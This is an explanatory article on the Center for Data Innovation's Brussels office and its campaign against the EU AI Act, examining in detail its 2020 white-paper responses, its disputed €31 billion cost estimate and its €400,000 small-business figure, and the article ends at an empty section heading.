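# The Center for Data Innovation's Brussels Office and Its Campaign Against the EU AI Act

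## The Brussels office and its answer to the 2020 white paper

The Center for Data Innovation studies data, technology and public policy. It is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, and has had a European programme since 2015, which began in Brussels. From 2020 onwards, its staff argued against the European Union plans that led to the AI Act, the regulation on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024. The Center is best known in that debate for a 2021 estimate that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years, but its position took shape in 2020, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a white paper on AI (a document that sets out policy options before any law exists) and invited comments.

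### The Center and its parent

ITIF launched the Center in 2013 and opened the Brussels programme in November 2015, with Paul MacDonnell as head of European policy. Daniel Castro, the Center's director, was also a vice president of ITIF. ITIF's announcement covered smart cities, the Internet of Things and digital trade, and did not mention AI. In it, ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said Europe's policymakers needed "an impartial source of expert research and analysis" and offered the Center as one.

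Eline Chivot later led the office, as Chivot and Castro announced in *Center for Data Innovation Welcomes Eline Chivot to Lead Brussels Office*. The appointment probably dates from about 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, because Castro mentioned policymakers who were then implementing new data protection laws. Chivot had worked for a Dutch think tank and then for one of Brussels' largest trade associations, where, by the Center's account, she managed relations with the digital technology industry. She spoke for the Center on the white paper in 2020 and has since left. Benjamin Mueller wrote the July 2021 cost estimate and defended it against the Commission, and Patrick Grady wrote about the Act after him.

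The Center for Data Innovation's *Response to the European Commission's Consultation on the European Strategy for Data* (2020) lists Washington and Brussels as its staff's locations. In comments to a US government agency, the Center for Data Innovation (2023) added London, which was by then outside the EU.

The Center's demands also changed once the Act became law. In *Comments to the European Commission on Its Apply AI Strategy*, Bhatti (2025) urged the EU to favour practical, near-term uses of AI and to lower barriers to adoption. In the full text, *Written Evidence Submission on the European Union's Apply AI Strategy* (2025), the Center for Data Innovation did not ask for repeal, but for clearer compliance guidance, lighter documentation and broad access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where firms can try out products. It wanted this relief for large developers as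 well as small firms because, it argued, small firms build on the large ones' tools. ITIF made the same complaint in the headline of its October statement, *Brussels Can't Fix AI Adoption Without Fixing Its Regulations* (2025).

The Center's impartiality became part of the dispute. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021), a hostile article on the cost estimate, named eight members of ITIF's board. They came from TSMC, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Facebook, Qualcomm and Google, and one had worked for the telecoms company Sprint until 2020. All eight held, or had held, posts in government affairs or public policy. Tech Monitor, a trade publication that covered the dispute more soberly, called ITIF "pro-industry". ITIF describes itself as independent, nonprofit and nonpartisan.

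These descriptions are compatible, because a think tank can be independent of political parties and still have a board full of people whose employers would be subject to the law. The list is good evidence of who oversees ITIF, and it is relevant to the Center, which is part of ITIF. It does not include sums of money or show that any company shaped a particular paper. It also does not establish whether the Center's arguments are right, but it is a fair reason to check them with some care.

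### The AI Act in brief

The Act regulates AI mainly according to its use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Its main requirements apply to systems intended for high-risk uses, such as grading students or screening job applicants. A third tier of systems is subject only to transparency duties, such as making sure people know that a chatbot is a machine. Most other AI systems face few or no new duties. The final Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal lacked.

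Nearly all of the Center's objections concern the high-risk tier, which includes software that ranks job applicants. Under the 2021 proposal, a company selling such software (the "provider") had to train it on data that was complete, representative and free of errors, keep detailed technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and make the product accurate and secure. It also needed a quality management system, meaning documented procedures that keep its products in line with the rules. Before the sale, it had to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the software met the requirements, and enter the software in an EU database. After the sale, it had to monitor the product, repeat the assessment if the product changed substantially, and cooperate with the authorities. The Next Web took its list of these duties from the Center's 2021 report, and praised the explanation but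 rejected the conclusions. The largest fine in the proposal was €30 million or 6 percent of annual turnover.

The final Act keeps this structure. It also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* lists an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights among these duties. The data rule is softer in the final text, which requires data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible".

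The Commission published the white paper on 19 February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a political deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the date for most of the remaining rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring, and August 2027 for the rules on AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

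In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. The new dates would be December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for regulated products. BEUC, the umbrella group of Europe's national consumer organisations, was uneasy about the package. Its *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites reports that the proposal mostly met the demands of large technology companies.

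### The case against the white paper

In 2020, when the rules were still undecided, the Commission aimed to promote the uptake of AI and to address the risks of some uses. cep's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by a German policy institute, lists the plan's regulatory measures: changes to existing laws, additional requirements for high-risk applications, and a voluntary label for the rest. An application would count as high-risk if it both carried significant risks and belonged to a sector where such risks were likely. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that wanted firmer rules, called this wording slightly tautological in *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*.

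The Center began objecting to the white paper before it was published. *How the EU Should Revise its AI White Paper* (Castro and Chivot, 2020) was based on early drafts and gave the fullest account of the Center's reasoning. Chivot followed it with a statement on the day the white paper came out, a formal response in June and further comments in September.

Castro and Chivot first argued that the EU's extensive rules on consumer protection and digital systems, including the GDPR, were "likely sufficient" for any new concern that AI might raise. They wrote that regulators should usually govern activities rather than AI systems. For example, an employer must hire fairly whether or not it uses software to do so. Chivot pointed out in her statement on publication day, *EU Should Be Building Connections, Not Walls*, that the Commission itself acknowledged how much product safety and liability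 law applied to AI.

Nobody in the consultation seems to have denied that. The disagreement was over whether existing law was enough. The Commission held that it left gaps, and BEUC (2020) agreed. BEUC accepted that data protection, discrimination and product safety law all covered AI, but it judged the framework unfit for the purpose. To fill the gaps, it wanted consumers to have rights to an explanation and to object, and authorities to have the power to inspect systems. The hiring example is weaker than it looks because a rejected applicant already has a right to fair treatment but may never learn that a program ranked her low, and without that knowledge the right is hard to use.

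The second step concerned the burden of proof. ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines the precautionary principle as the idea that governments should limit the use of a technology that may cause harm until its proponents show that it is safe. ITIF preferred what it called the innovation principle, which holds that governments should let innovations spread because most do more good than harm and their risks are modest and reversible. Under this principle, governments should add new rules only where market forces, lawsuits and existing regulation will probably fail and the harm would be more than minor.

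ITIF supported this with past alarms that, in its telling, had come to nothing. Privacy campaigners had warned that radio chips in passports would let terrorists track travellers, but the chips ended up speeding people through border control. European bans on genetically modified crops had raised food prices and cost African farmers income. The examples show that precaution has costs, but ITIF chose them from cases in which the fear had, by its account, proved unfounded. A list that included asbestos would give a different impression. ITIF accepted precaution for nuclear power, because a mistake there could be catastrophic. So its disagreement with the Commission is largely factual, about how severe AI's harms are and how easy they are to undo.

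In its June response, the Center accused the Commission of embracing the precautionary principle. That is only partly fair, because the white paper reserved its mandatory requirements for high-risk applications and left the others to a voluntary label. BEUC evidently found the white paper not precautionary enough, since it urged the Commission to take a precautionary approach in its legislation. BEUC asked that technologies capable of significant harm stay off the market until they had been tested and certified, with outright bans as a last resort. It also wanted some duties, such as transparency, to apply to every AI system, with stricter duties for riskier systems.

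Third, Castro and Chivot opposed conformity assessments for a broad set of AI products. They argued that the checks would take time and money, might force companies to reveal trade secrets, and would lead some firms to launch elsewhere. They also feared that the Commission would require training data that met specific EU rules, which would leave companies with less data and force them to retrain systems for Europe. European data alone, they argued, was not diverse enough for products used worldwide. They also worried that the Commission would treat entire sectors as high-risk, including uses that pose little danger, such as a public authority's chatbot for routine questions.

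Some of this criticism fits the drafts better than the later texts. The published test for high risk covered the use as well as the sector, so the chatbot would probably not have counted as high-risk. The Act as adopted sets quality standards for training data but does not require the data to be European. It also lets most providers of high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education do the conformity assessment themselves, which BEUC had wanted to rule out for high-risk applications. The general point about cost still holds, since documentation and checks always cost money, but Castro and Chivot gave no figure in February 2020.

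ITIF's *Response to the Public Consultation for the European Commission's White Paper* (2020), submitted separately two days before the Center's response, treats conformity assessment as a trade barrier to foreign firms. EU product law reserves third-party testing for designated bodies inside the EU. If the same rule applied to AI, ITIF argued, a foreign developer could not rely on a laboratory at home, and the EU would be imposing the kind of local requirement that it opposes at the World Trade Organization. ITIF added that other countries might copy the scheme and use it against European exporters. Its most concrete evidence was the EU's recent rules for medical devices, where both standards and testing capacity had fallen short. This evidence concerned whether the system would work at all, for European firms as much as for foreign ones. ITIF conceded that governments might have a role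 in testing some applications.

The Center's own response came on 14 June. Chivot (2020), in *Response to the European Commission's Consultation on the White Paper*, called the Commission's message contradictory because it promised to avoid overly prescriptive rules and strengthen European competitiveness, but then proposed measures that would slow AI down. She called the plan for checking AI systems onerous. She also complained that the Commission did not emphasise data quality, which seems inconsistent with the Center's opposition in February to mandatory rules on data quality. Perhaps the Center wanted better data as a policy goal and objected only to making it a condition of sale.

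The Center's last recommended step was for the Commission to encourage voluntary industry best practices and consider new regulation only in high-risk scenarios with "clear evidence of consumer harm". Ambur (2020) reproduced this passage of the response in a message to a web standards mailing list, along with another in which the Center urged the EU to agree on norms with other democracies if it wanted its values to prevail over China's.

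Much of the dispute depends on what counts as evidence. BEUC cited a survey by its German member in which 75 percent of consumers regarded automated decisions as a risk if the underlying data and principles were unclear. The Center could reasonably answer that the survey shows consumers are worried, not that they have been harmed. But if regulators wait for proof of harm, some people will be harmed first. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a later defence of the Act, connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators at first know too little about a technology to write good rules, and by the time they know enough, the technology is hard to change. The paper recommends acting early and keeping the rules adaptable. The Center preferred to wait, and was more confident that courts and markets would correct mistakes along the way.

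Other respondents divided along similar lines. Razis, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted investment and stable rules ahead of an ambitious new framework. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, disputed the Center's economic argument in its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. It argued that accidents and misuse would destroy the trust on which the industry depends, so careful regulation would help European firms compete. Joanna Bryson, a professor of technology and ethics in Berlin, called the white paper "an excellent document" in *Regulating AI as a pervasive technology* (2020). She was later among the critics of the Center's cost estimate.

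By September the Commission had published a roadmap with four policy options: non-binding "soft law" to support industry's own efforts, a law creating a voluntary label, a law with mandatory requirements for some or all AI, and a combination of these. The Center's comments, which Chivot summarised in *Response to the European Commission's Roadmap on Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, addressed each option in turn. The position the Center had set out in June is closest to soft law. Financial firms leaned the same way. AFME, which represents banks and other firms in Europe's financial markets, supported soft law. The European Banking Federation (EBF, 2020) preferred it to the label, but noted that the Commission had not explained how firms would report on their own compliance. This was a weakness in the option, because a voluntary system gives outsiders little to check. In April 2021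 the Commission proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk systems.

### Algorithmic accountability

The Center had published its own alternative two years before the white paper. In *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, New and Castro (2018) proposed that the law hold the operator of an algorithm responsible for its results. Operators would need controls that let them verify that a system works as they intend, and find and correct harmful outcomes. As ITIF (2018) explained when the report came out, regulators would apply penalties on a sliding scale, from punishment for companies that caused harm on purpose to little or none for those whose errors were unintentional and harmless.

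For the hiring software, this shifts regulation from the seller to the employer, and from before the sale to after something has gone wrong. A careful employer would escape most of the paperwork that the AI Act requires of providers. But biased software tends to fall between the two ends of the scale, since it does harm that nobody intended. *Whither Algorithmic Accountability*, a mostly friendly review from the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, praised the report's flowchart for deciding on penalties after a consumer has been injured, and suggested that regulators and industry also consider what to do before any injury occurs. BEUC wanted independent checks before a high-risk system goes on the market and continued checks by authorities afterwards.

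Mueller returned to this model in 2021, when the Act was a formal proposal. That August, the Center told the Commission that it agreed AI needed "a well-designed regulatory framework" and offered changes to the draft (ITIF, 2021). Mueller likewise told Tech Monitor that his paper did not argue against all regulation. He saw "no urgent need to rush", because EU law already protected workers and prohibited discrimination and the abuse of market power. He said legislators should base any response on evidence if those laws proved unsuitable for AI, and he recommended algorithmic accountability in the meantime. A Commission spokesperson replied that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' good will.

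## The estimate that the Act would cost €31 billion

In July 2021, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put a figure on the Center's warnings about cost. It estimated that the law would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years, with the annual cost reaching €10.9 billion by 2025. It also predicted that the expense would deter companies and cut investment in AI by almost 20 percent. Mueller said he had based the estimate on the Commission's own impact assessment, which made it harder to dismiss as an opponent's guess.

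### How Mueller reached the total

The numbers came from a cost study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had written for the Commission with two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. The Commission drew on this support study for its impact assessment, the official analysis of the proposal's costs and benefits, but estimated much lower costs. Mueller attributed the 17 percent overhead he used to reach his total to the impact assessment, although it appears in the support study.

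In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) imagined an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They estimated the cost of meeting five requirements from the 2020 white paper, on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. For each requirement, they listed the tasks involved, took the time for each task from standard tables used by the German government, and valued that time at €32 an hour. This came to about 343 hours of work, or €10,977. Extra staff, security testing and other purchases added €18,300, for a total of €29,277 a year, or 17.22 percent of the development cost.

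Renda and colleagues then treated the European AI market as a large number of such systems. They divided forecast spending by €170,000 and multiplied the result by €29,277, which amounts to taking 17.22 percent of the spending. In their higher forecast, EU spending on AI rose from €15.5 billion in 2021 to €66.3 billion in 2025. If the law covered every AI system, compliance would cost €2.7 billion in 2021, €3.8 billion in 2022, €5.5 billion in 2023, €7.9 billion in 2024 and €11.4 billion in 2025. These add up to €31.3 billion, which is almost certainly the source of the €31 billion estimate.

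The lower forecast would have given €13.6 billion. Mueller's choice of the higher forecast is defensible, because Renda and colleagues thought it more likely. His €10.9 billion for 2025 is slightly below their €11.4 billion, and rounding 17.22 percent down to 17 does not fully explain the difference.

It is not possible to tell how he got from a 17 percent cost to a loss of almost 20 percent of investment. The press release attributes the loss to the deterrent effect of compliance costs, but contains no calculation. Tech Monitor equated the loss with the €10.9 billion, which is only about 16 percent of the spending forecast for 2025. A company with a fixed budget that had to add 17 cents of compliance to every euro of development could afford about 15 percent less AI. A 20 percent loss is conceivable, but it would need evidence that companies would cut their AI projects by slightly more than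 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in cost.

The two headline figures are also hard to reconcile. The €31 billion compliance cost assumes that all the forecast investment goes ahead. If a fifth of it did not, compliance would cost about €25 billion, and the remaining harm would be the lost value of the projects that did not go ahead.

Mueller left that harm out of his total. He listed lower productivity growth and a likely brain drain, as founders found it easier to set up elsewhere. ITIF's summary of the report also listed less investment in start-ups and slower digitisation of the economy. These effects could be real, but nobody in the dispute measured them.

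There are better documented reasons to think that 17 percent is too low for a company starting from nothing. Renda and colleagues excluded outside legal advice, which they found cost €250 to €1,600 an hour. They also excluded most one-off initial costs and did not price the delay from waiting for certification. At one of their workshops, most experts said that €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists.

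### All AI or only high-risk AI

The Commission's main objection was that Mueller had applied the 17 percent to all AI investment, when the costly duties covered only high-risk applications. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) made the same point on 24 September. CEPS was hardly neutral, since it was defending its own work for the Commission, but the arithmetic supports the objection. The €31 billion estimate applies the same 17 percent to a company selling software that ranks job applicants, which would have had the full set of duties under the proposal, and to a company selling software that predicts how much stock a warehouse needs, which would have had almost none.

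The mistake was easy to make because Renda and colleagues' conclusion puts the cost of compliance at "roughly 17% of total AI investment cost" without mentioning high-risk systems. DataGuidance, a regulatory news service, read the figure the same way in its headline, *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. Razis, at the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote that the Act would consume as much as 17 percent of AI investment in Europe. However, the sentence after the 17% figure in the study's conclusion puts the 2022 cost of a law covering only high-risk systems at €131 million to €345 million.

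That range assumes that 10 percent of AI systems are high-risk. Renda and colleagues used the same assumption and, after deducting the cost of what companies would do anyway, projected a cost of €347 million to €726 million in 2025. CEPS directed readers to this projection instead of Mueller's total. The European Commission's impact assessment put the high-risk share at 5 to 15 percent.

Mueller replied to Tech Monitor that the 10 percent figure was arbitrary. By his own count, up to 35 percent of the European economy was exposed. He had added up the output, about €3.4 trillion, of the sectors he considered high-risk: education, finance and insurance, health, IT, technical and scientific activities, social work, and critical infrastructure.

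The Commission answered that the Act did not treat every AI application in a listed area as high-risk. CEPS gave the example of education, where the proposal covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. A school's timetabling software would not count. Mueller's list also includes IT and technical and scientific activities, which do not appear in ITIF's own summary of the high-risk areas. Counting by sector also misses some high-risk uses. ITIF's summary includes employment, which cuts across all sectors, so a supermarket chain that screens applicants with AI would be subject to the rules even though retail is not on Mueller's list.

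A sector's share of economic output also differs from its share of AI spending, since some sectors use far more AI than others. This matters less than one might expect. Renda and colleagues weighted each sector by its output and its rate of AI adoption, and on their weights for 2025 Mueller's sectors account for about 40 percent, if critical infrastructure means water and electricity supply. Assuming that everything in those sectors is high-risk is a larger error.

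Even if Mueller's 35 percent were right, his headline figure of €31 billion would still be too high. The table multiplies €31 billion by each disputed share. The results are simple arithmetic, not published estimates, and do not deduct the cost of things companies would do without the law.

| Share of AI spending under the high-risk rules | Origin of the share | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
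| 100% | Implicit in Mueller's total | €31 billion |
| 35% | Mueller's count of exposed sectors | about €10.9 billion |
| 10% | Renda and colleagues' assumption | €3.1 billion |
| 5–15% | The Commission's range | €1.6–4.7 billion |

The €10.9 billion in the second row is a five-year total, and matches Mueller's annual figure for 2025 only by coincidence. By his own account of how much of the economy was exposed, the headline figure should have been about a third of what he published. He came close to acknowledging how much this mattered when he said, in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), an excerpt from a press article, that the debate rested on "what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk".

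Mueller had a stronger case when he called the 10 percent figure arbitrary. Renda and colleagues stated it as an assumption and wrote that the real proportion was unknown, and nobody had counted actual systems. The Commission reasoned that high-risk applications would be exceptional, but conceded that it could not estimate the cost precisely until legislators had settled the list. CEPS accepted that researchers could challenge the figure and that the final Act might cost more or less than its study predicted. Mueller also argued that the share would probably grow, because the Act's definitions were vague and regulators could add to the list.

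### What companies would do anyway

The Commission and CEPS also objected that Mueller had ignored the business-as-usual factor, the deduction for work that companies would do without the law. For example, a company that sells hiring software would test it anyway, because customers will not pay for software that does not work. The Act's cost includes only the additional testing and paperwork it requires.

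Renda and colleagues' estimate of the deduction was fairly rough. They assumed that companies could avoid at most half of the cost, and that sectors that already handle a lot of data, above all IT, would be the best prepared. They expected other sectors to catch up over time. The deduction grew from about 9 percent in the early years to 36 percent in 2025, which reduced the cost for the €170,000 system from €29,277 to €18,629, or 11 percent of the system's value.

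In its impact assessment, the Commission dropped two of the five requirements from its total for suppliers of AI, which explains most of the difference between the two documents.

| Requirement | Cost per system in the support study | Treatment in the impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 | Counted |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted |
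| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | Left out, as normal business practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Left out, as a running cost for the user |

This left around €10,000 per system. The Commission cut that by another third to account for business as usual, leaving €6,000–7,000, which it described as roughly 4 to 5 percent of €170,000 (the figure is closer to 4). Applying that percentage to €65 billion of investment in 2025 gave a total of about €3 billion if the law covered all AI, and €100 million to €500 million if it covered only high-risk AI. Verification by outside bodies would add about €100 million.

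It is reasonable to leave out the cost of accuracy for a competent company, but excluding human oversight from an economy-wide total is harder to defend, because it is still a cost to the economy when the user pays it instead of the supplier. The Commission reported the cost of oversight separately, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each system that needs it. The €100–500 million figure alone therefore understates the cost to Europe as a whole.

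On business as usual, Mueller answered that if companies already did all this, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". This is partly right, since the more companies already comply, the less the Act costs and the less it changes. But the Commission's refusal to rely on good will is consistent with a mix of careful companies that would pay little and careless ones that would have to catch up. Customers also notice some failings more easily than others. An employer will probably notice if hiring software recommends people who cannot do the job, but may not notice that it marks down women. Rules on data and documentation may therefore be needed even if companies test for accuracy anyway. Mueller's reply also concerns whether the law was worthwhile, and does not justify assuming that every company would pay the full 17 percent.

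The business-as-usual deduction changes the total much less than the high-risk share does. In the support study's higher forecast, the deduction lowers the five-year cost from €31.3 billion to €24.2 billion. Restricting the law to 10 percent of systems then lowers it to €2.4 billion. Adding conformity assessments, which Mueller's total omitted, raises it to €4.4 billion. The last figure is probably too high for the Act as proposed, because Renda and colleagues assumed that every high-risk system would need an outside examiner, while the Commission let most providers check their own systems.

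### Benefits and the cost of doing nothing

A Commission spokesperson also complained that Mueller had counted only costs. The spokesperson argued that the Act would give companies legal certainty and make the public more willing to accept AI, and that a reputation for trustworthy products would help European firms export. Mueller replied that there was no evidence that a "trust gap" existed or that it explained Europe's lack of successful AI start-ups. He regarded the gap as a talking point that regulators used to justify intervening.

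The Commission had no good measurement to set against this. In its impact assessment, it wrote that the effect on investment would depend on the balance between higher costs and higher demand, but it did not estimate that balance. It did cite a European Parliament study's forecast that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030, compared with separate national action. That forecast deserves at least as much suspicion as Mueller's.

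The Commission argued that if the EU did nothing, member states would probably pass their own rules, and a company selling hiring software in several countries might have to satisfy several incompatible sets. Mueller compared the Act with a Europe that had no new AI rules. Measured against separate national laws, the extra cost of the Act would be smaller, and might even be negative.

The Commission also accepted that the Act could make some products unprofitable. Its example was recruitment software that is profitable only if the provider does not have to prevent it from discriminating against women. The Commission wrote that the right to equal treatment should prevail over the lost business in such a case. A total in euros counts the loss of that product as a cost, regardless of how it treated female applicants.

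### The high-risk share in the final Act

Legislators later narrowed the high-risk category. Under Article 6(3) of the final Act, a system in a listed area does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The exemption can cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task (such as finding duplicate job applications), improve work a person has already completed, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. It never applies to a system that profiles people, such as one that ranks job candidates on their personal characteristics. Providers who rely on the exemption must document their reasoning.

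This weakens Mueller's prediction that the share would only go up, but does not refute it, since legislators also added uses to the list, such as pricing life and health insurance. The exemption also did not make it easy to tell which systems were high-risk. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by February 2026. In late May, the law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are “High-Risk” Under EU AI Act* (2026) reported that the Commission had published a draft.

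Companies' expectations were closer to Mueller's share than to the Commission's. The FII Institute, a Saudi non-profit foundation, cites a study in which nearly a third of European AI start-ups thought the high-risk rules covered their product, while 40 percent were unsure. This is evidence of confusion more than of the true share, because founders may misjudge the law and a third of start-ups does not necessarily account for a third of AI spending. But confusion also costs money, since a company unsure whether the rules apply may pay a lawyer to find out or prepare for duties it does not have.

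Mueller's estimate covers 2021 to 2025, but the high-risk duties did not apply in any of those years. He could not have foreseen the whole delay, and Renda and colleagues had assumed a start in 2022. Still, the Act was only a proposal in July 2021, and he attributed about €6.5 billion of the €31 billion to 2021 and 2022. The total is better read as the cost of five years under a law covering all AI, whenever those years begin.

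### The figure after 2021

The Center does not seem to have answered CEPS or corrected the estimate. In December 2021, ten weeks after the CEPS critique, *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) still referred to designated "high-risk" sectors. On the Center's website, Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* still gives both the €31 billion figure and the fall in investment of almost 20 percent, with no note about the dispute.

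Both numbers reappeared in March 2026, when the EU was debating whether to delay the high-risk rules. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), the director general of DIGITALEUROPE, a digital industry trade association, argued for a delay and for lighter treatment of machinery and medical devices. The article has the €31 billion in its headline and mentions a possible 20 percent cut in AI investment in its text, but credits neither number to the Center. It also includes DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of the Act's cost, €3.3 billion a year, which is well above the Commission's range but only about half the yearly average implied by the headline.

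## The estimate that a small business would pay €400,000

In the press release, Mueller wrote that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 to comply for one high-risk product, and that this would consume about 40 percent of its profits. That percentage implies a profit of about €1 million, or a margin of 10 percent. At a 5 percent margin, the same cost would take 80 percent of profits, and at a 20 percent margin it would take a fifth.

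The figure comes from the support study's estimates for a quality management system (QMS). CEPS supposed that Mueller had reached €401,450 by adding €71,400 for a year's upkeep to €330,050, the highest cost of setting up a QMS and getting one product approved. But Renda and colleagues had already printed that total in the study, as the top of a range that starts at €264,400. Mueller applied it to a different kind of company.

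### What the money pays for

Renda and colleagues took most of their figures from Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips. He described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device in the EU. At a workshop, six of the 11 experts who responded thought his estimates were the most realistic. The table groups some of the smaller items and corrects the two column headings, which the study swapped by mistake.

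| Item | Company without a QMS | Company with a QMS |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the QMS | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Training staff and documenting the QMS | €4,800 | €4,270 |
| Outside audit of the QMS | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
| Information security system and its audit | €62,550 | €62,550 |
| Documentation for the product | €10,000–30,000 | €10,000–30,000 |
| Outside review of that documentation | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 |
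| **Total one-off cost** | **€193,000–330,050** | **€117,750–174,800** |
| Upkeep per year | €71,400 | €71,400 |

Of the €71,400 in upkeep, €62,400 is for one full-time employee to look after the quality management system (QMS). Renda and colleagues wrote that a company with an existing QMS would bear this cost anyway, but they still counted the full €71,400 for such a company. By their own reasoning, its additional upkeep would be about €9,000, for the yearly audit.

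Mueller called the €400,000 a total, but it does not include the €29,277 that Renda and colleagues estimated for meeting the requirements on data, oversight and accuracy. Adding it would raise the maximum to about €430,000, though some paperwork would be counted twice.

### How well the figure fits a small business

The Commission objected that Cobbaert had described a company of 100 people, while Mueller's small business had up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. (In Tech Monitor's account, the Commission official wrongly attributed the support study to the European Investment Bank.) Renda and colleagues had also made an estimate for 50 employees. They assumed that about half of the set-up cost was fixed, that the other half rose with the number of staff, and that upkeep cost the same regardless of company size. On these assumptions, the first year would cost €216,000 to €319,000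 without an existing quality management system and €159,000 to €202,000 with one. The highest of these figures is about a fifth below Mueller's but would still take 32 percent of his example's profits.

A bigger problem is that the estimate is based on medical devices. A medical device usually needs approval from a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to check products. Under the 2021 proposal, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have checked its own product. Without the outside audits and reviews, Cobbaert's range for a company of 100 people falls from €264,400–401,450 to €187,300–287,300.

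Most of the companies that did need outside approval made products that EU safety law already covered. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) said that these companies already had a QMS. It presumed the same of companies selling remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, because customers would not risk using a badly controlled system. A company would therefore pay the full €400,000 only if it needed outside approval and had no QMS, as might be true of a start-up selling face recognition. The Commission called this case "truly exceptional", and for the full amount it was probably right.

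The Commission's case for leaving out the quality management system (QMS) altogether was weaker. Commission staff said counting it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one, according to the press excerpt on ITIF's website. But the reasons in the impact assessment concern products that need outside approval. A hiring software company would also have needed a QMS, and no product safety law had required it to build one. The Commission counted only €6,000 to €7,000 per system for such a company, although its own contractors thought setting up a QMS could cost €80,000 or more. The Commission's figure is about as unreliable for a new software company as Mueller's is for an established manufacturer.

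The press release is also wrong about who pays. Mueller wrote that the cost would fall on a business that "deploys" a high-risk system, but CEPS pointed out that only providers need a QMS. A supermarket that buys hiring software would mainly pay for someone to oversee it, which the Commission estimated would cost €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The provider would probably also pass on part of its own costs in the software's price.

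This matters because many more companies use AI than sell it. In a survey in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Arthur Cox, 61 percent of respondents described their organisation as a deployer and 14 percent as a provider. The other 25 percent did not know. Some of the deployers may be mistaken, because a company that significantly alters a system can become its provider, and 40 percent of respondents were working with outside developers on custom tools.

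CEPS's last point was that a company sets up a quality management system only once. On Cobbaert's figures, a second product would add €13,000 to €37,500 for documentation and review. Mueller specified one product, so he made no error here, but multiplying €400,000 by the number of products a company sells would overstate the cost.

### Established firms and new ones

Mueller told Tech Monitor that the Commission's defence helped his case, because if most companies already had a QMS, the Act would favour them over newcomers without one. He challenged the Commission to reimburse any company that had to pay for one. The challenge was fair, since reimbursement would have cost little if hardly any company needed it. The spokesperson pointed instead to support measures in the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI.

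That December, Barczentewicz and Mueller developed the argument. They wrote that the critics had counted only existing companies, when the promise of a new technology lies largely in companies that do not yet exist.

This is the best argument for taking the QMS cost seriously, and Renda and colleagues largely agreed with it. They warned that the upfront cost could keep small firms out of the market, and some of their interviewees said they might avoid regulated AI altogether. Under their formula, a company of ten without a QMS would pay roughly €177,000 to €252,000 in its first year, or about €18,000 to €25,000 per employee. A company of 100 would pay €2,600 to €4,000 per employee.

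Renda and colleagues were nevertheless not very worried about the effect on small firms. They compared the Act with the GDPR, which by one estimate cost a company of 100 people €33,000 to €49,500, and concluded that the AI rules would not make investment substantially unprofitable. This is not very reassuring, because their own QMS estimate for a company of that size is at least five times the GDPR figure.

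The Commission expected small firms to gain more than large ones from public trust in AI and from one set of rules across Europe. It wrote in its impact assessment that the Act would not create a barrier to entry for small firms. On the next page, it accepted that support measures would not fully offset the costs and that some small firms might stay out of certain high-risk markets.

But Mueller's argument does not support the figure as he first presented it. The press release describes a "typical" small or mid-sized enterprise, and a business with €10 million in turnover and €1 million in profit is already established. Many start-ups have no profits, so it matters more to them whether investors will pay for a QMS before the product earns anything. Nobody in the dispute estimated how many companies would fail to start for lack of that funding.

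### Haataja and Bryson's critique

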